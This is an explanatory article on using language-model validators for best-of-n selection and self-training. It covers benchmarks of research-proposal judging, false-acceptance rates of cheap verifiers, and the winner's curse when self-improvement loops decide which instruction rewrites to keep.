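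The best model in the 2025 experiments passed validation on 15% of the unsolved questions, and human reviewers confirmed that some of the answers that passed were correct. Screening therefore cut the reviewers' reading from 500 answers to about 75. Reviewers can learn from those 75 how often the validator accepts a wrong answer, but they would also have to read a sample of the rejected answers to estimate how many correct ones it rejected.

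### Judging research proposals

Unlike an unsolved question, which may have an answer that someone can confirm later, a research proposal has no answer to check, and experts disagree about which proposals are good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers, four per question, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but more came from different expectations about what would work or different weights on importance, novelty and feasibility.

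The benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which one researcher was highly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed on an estimated 77% of these clearer cases. This agreement doesn't show whether the preferred proposal would have led to better research.

The best of 19 models, Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs, and none of the others was clearly better than chance. Even the 60% could partly be luck, because scores from guessing on 92 pairs have a standard deviation of about five points, and the best of 19 guessing models would score about 60% on average. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time, and guessing would be less likely to produce these gains. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models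 on general benchmarks for AI agents.

The overall score of 60% may overstate how well Fable 5 would do at best-of-n, which always compares candidates for the same prompt. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same setup as the 60%, Fable 5 was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question.

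The models seem to have given too much weight to how closely a proposal answered its question, although the instructions told both them and the researchers not to focus on this. They based 42% of their explanations for same-question pairs on it, and 5% for the others. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 points. This is a very small sample, but the result raises a concern about a validator that normally reads the prompt with each candidate. Swapping the order of the two proposals also moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

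The test may be unusually hard for language models, because Baig and colleagues had already put the proposals through several rounds of best-of-n selection with Opus 4.6 as the grader. A language model had rated the remaining proposals highly, so other models may have had trouble telling them apart. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 used little reasoning and apparently had no web search. More time might have improved both the labels and the predictions.

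To see what such accuracy would mean for selection, suppose a developer runs a knockout tournament among proposals, and the validator picks the better of any two with a fixed probability. The best proposal has to win every round:

| Proposals | Random choice | 60% accurate | 77% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 77% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 22% | 46% |
| 64 | 1.6% | 4.7% | 21% |

A validator with 60% accuracy would therefore miss the best of 64 proposals more than 95% of the time. It could still pick one that is better than average. If quality and scores follow bell curves, pairwise accuracy $A$ corresponds to a correlation between them of

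$$\rho = \sin\big(\pi(A - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

The correlation between a validator's scores and true quality is 0.31 if it ranks 60% of pairs correctly and 0.75 if it ranks 77% correctly. The highest-scoring of 64 proposals would then be 0.7 or 1.8 standard deviations better than average, compared with 2.3 for a perfect validator. These estimates are probably too high, because the benchmark contains only pairs that a researcher found easy to separate. They also assume that errors are random, but a validator biased toward proposals that restate the question would favor the same kind of proposal every time.

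Models do much better at research decisions when experiments return measurable results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, and a fixed coding agent ran them. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computation as the best human attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It could learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, but a validator comparing untested proposals has no results to learn from.

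### Training on selected outputs

A wrong choice in best-of-n normally affects one answer. If the developer also trains the generator on the chosen answers, it can affect later ones too. The loop has four steps:

1. The generator writes answers to a batch of questions.
2. The validator selects the answers it considers correct.
3. The developer trains the generator on the selected answers.
4. The new generator starts again with another batch.

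V-STaR used a similar loop, but its labels came from an answer key or a set of tests. When a learned validator supplies the labels, wrong answers enter the training data at step 2, and the generator learns to imitate them along with the right ones.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how many wrong answers a validator accepts in a cascade, a system that saves money by having a cheap generator answer every question. The validator checks each answer, and an expensive teacher model replaces the ones the validator rejects. The researchers used math problems with known answers, but hid the answer key from the validator and used it to identify the validator's mistakes.

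On hard MATH problems, a 7-billion-parameter generator was wrong 39% of the time, and the validator, GPT-4o mini, accepted 42% of its wrong answers. Even if the validator accepted every correct answer, 21% of the answers it accepted would be wrong, and a developer who trained the generator on them would be training it on those errors.

A stronger validator, GPT-4.1, accepted only about 5% of the wrong answers but rejected 46% of all answers. Rajput and colleagues argue that this cancels the savings, since the teacher then has to answer nearly half of the questions. But most of the rejections are due to the weak generator, since even a perfect validator would have rejected 39% of all answers.

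False acceptance also rose with the generator's ability, as Iyengar found for test suites. When GPT-4o mini checked GSM8K solutions, the rate rose from 12% for a 0.5-billion-parameter generator to 55% for a 14-billion-parameter one. A training loop that improves the generator could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

### When the validator also measures progress

Rajput and colleagues ran a more cautious version of the loop that trains only on the teacher's answers to rejected questions. This keeps wrong accepted answers from becoming labels, but nothing corrects them.

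With a 7-billion-parameter generator on GSM8K, the validator estimated that about 3% of the answers delivered to users were wrong, and this estimate barely changed between rounds even though the true error rate ranged from 14% to 32%. A system that received no training stayed near 13%, so the loop had made the answers worse.

Training on the hardest questions, with answers in another model's style, seems to have caused the damage by breaking the generator's own format. Wrong accepted answers were not the cause, since this loop never trained on them. The same thing happened with every teacher the researchers tried. Each experiment used a single training run, so the exact figures could vary, but the gap between the estimate and the truth is large.

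Rajput and colleagues also ask what would happen in a loop that did improve the generator. Let $q_0$ be the generator's initial error rate and $\beta_0$ the validator's initial false acceptance rate. They propose that the error rate among delivered answers eventually settles at

$$\varepsilon_\infty \lesssim q_0\beta_0$$

In the hard MATH example, $q_0\beta_0$ is 0.39 × 0.42, or about 16%. The validator detects the other 23 percentage points of error, which training can remove. If training removed all of them and changed nothing else, the validator would find no mistakes, but about 16% of the answers would still be wrong. Users would be no better off, because the teacher was already replacing the detectable mistakes.

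The paper calls this a conservation law and proves it for a simplified model with two populations. For real language models, it remains a conjecture because none of the training loops improved the generator. The formula also gives only an approximate upper limit, which the paper treats as a lower limit. Learning from detected mistakes might fix some undetected ones, which would reduce the error rate further.

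### Deciding whether to keep a change

After each round, the developer has to decide whether the new version is better than the old one. Developers usually score both on a small set of test items and keep the new version if it scores higher. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies this decision in loops where a model rewrites its own instructions. The model's weights stay the same in these loops, but a developer comparing retrained models faces a similar problem.

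Their test items had known answers, so a mistaken validator was not the difficulty. The scores were misleading because there were few items, which exposed the choice among rewrites to the winner's curse. Hu and Tang calculate its size. If the best-scoring of $K$ rewrites wins, its measured gain over the current instruction exceeds its true gain by an average of

$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,\kappa_K + \mathbb{E}[c]$$

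Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewrites' true effects, and $e$ is the standard deviation of the measurement error particular to each rewrite. $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four rewrites. $c$ is an error that all the rewrites share because the system compares them with the same instruction on the same items. It averages zero if the items are new.

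Suppose $s$ is 3 percentage points and $e$ is 6 points with 16 test items. Four times as many items halve $e$:

| Test items | Winner's measured lead over the average rewrite | True lead |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.9 points | 1.4 points |
| 64 | 4.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 256 | 3.5 points | 2.8 points |

The smallest test reports the largest lead and selects the worst winner.

The formula describes the best-scoring rewrite before the system decides whether to keep it. Keeping only apparent improvements adds to the bias when most rewrites lower accuracy. If a single rewrite lowers accuracy by 6 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 6 points, the rewrite will look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, its average measured gain will be about 3 points.

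Harmful rewrites were common in the experiments. A model's first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites did. The paper compares several rules for deciding when to keep the best-scoring one:

| Rule | Condition for keeping the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Greedy | It scores higher than the current instruction. |
| McNemar's test | On items where the two differ, its lead is too large to be likely by chance. |
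| PACE | A running bet on those items pays off enough. |
| Select-then-confirm | It wins on half of the items and also beats the current instruction on the other half. |
| Bayes gate | Its measured gain is positive, and so is its estimated true gain after allowing for luck and the usual effect of rewrites. |

For independent errors, the Bayes rule requires a measured gain of more than $-\mu e^2/s^2$, where $\mu$ is the average true effect of a rewrite. If the average rewrite in the example has a true effect of −2 points, the threshold is 8 points with 16 items and 0.5 points with 256. Using the rule requires estimates of $\mu$ and $s$, which could come from a pilot run with many more test items.

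This rule is best for a single decision if the estimates are right, but neither it nor select-then-confirm beat greedy selection over whole runs, possibly because the loops reused the same items in every round. An instruction that won through luck keeps its inflated score, so the next rewrite has to beat that score rather than the instruction's true accuracy. Greedy selection may therefore become stricter on its own, but it may also keep a lucky instruction too long.

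The reported scores were still much too high. After a complete greedy run with 16 items, the final instruction's score exceeded its accuracy on 600 separate items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. A larger test set also led to better final instructions on a question-classification task, but not on GSM8K.

Hu and Tang recommend scoring the first and the current instruction on 64 items not used in selection, which follows the same principle as using a held-out judge. This removed the average bias from the reported gain, though a single estimate was still off by about six points. The method works because those items have known answers. If a learned validator graded them instead, fresh items would remove the effect of luck in selection but not the validator's own errors, and the system in Rajput and colleagues' experiment would still report an error rate of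 about 3%.

A developer without an answer key can have people check a random sample of the accepted answers in each round. In the hard MATH example, a sample of 100 would contain about 21 wrong answers, give or take eight, which is enough to show that a validator is overconfident if its scores imply almost none. Checking is harder for work like research proposals, because two experts may disagree about which of two proposals is better.
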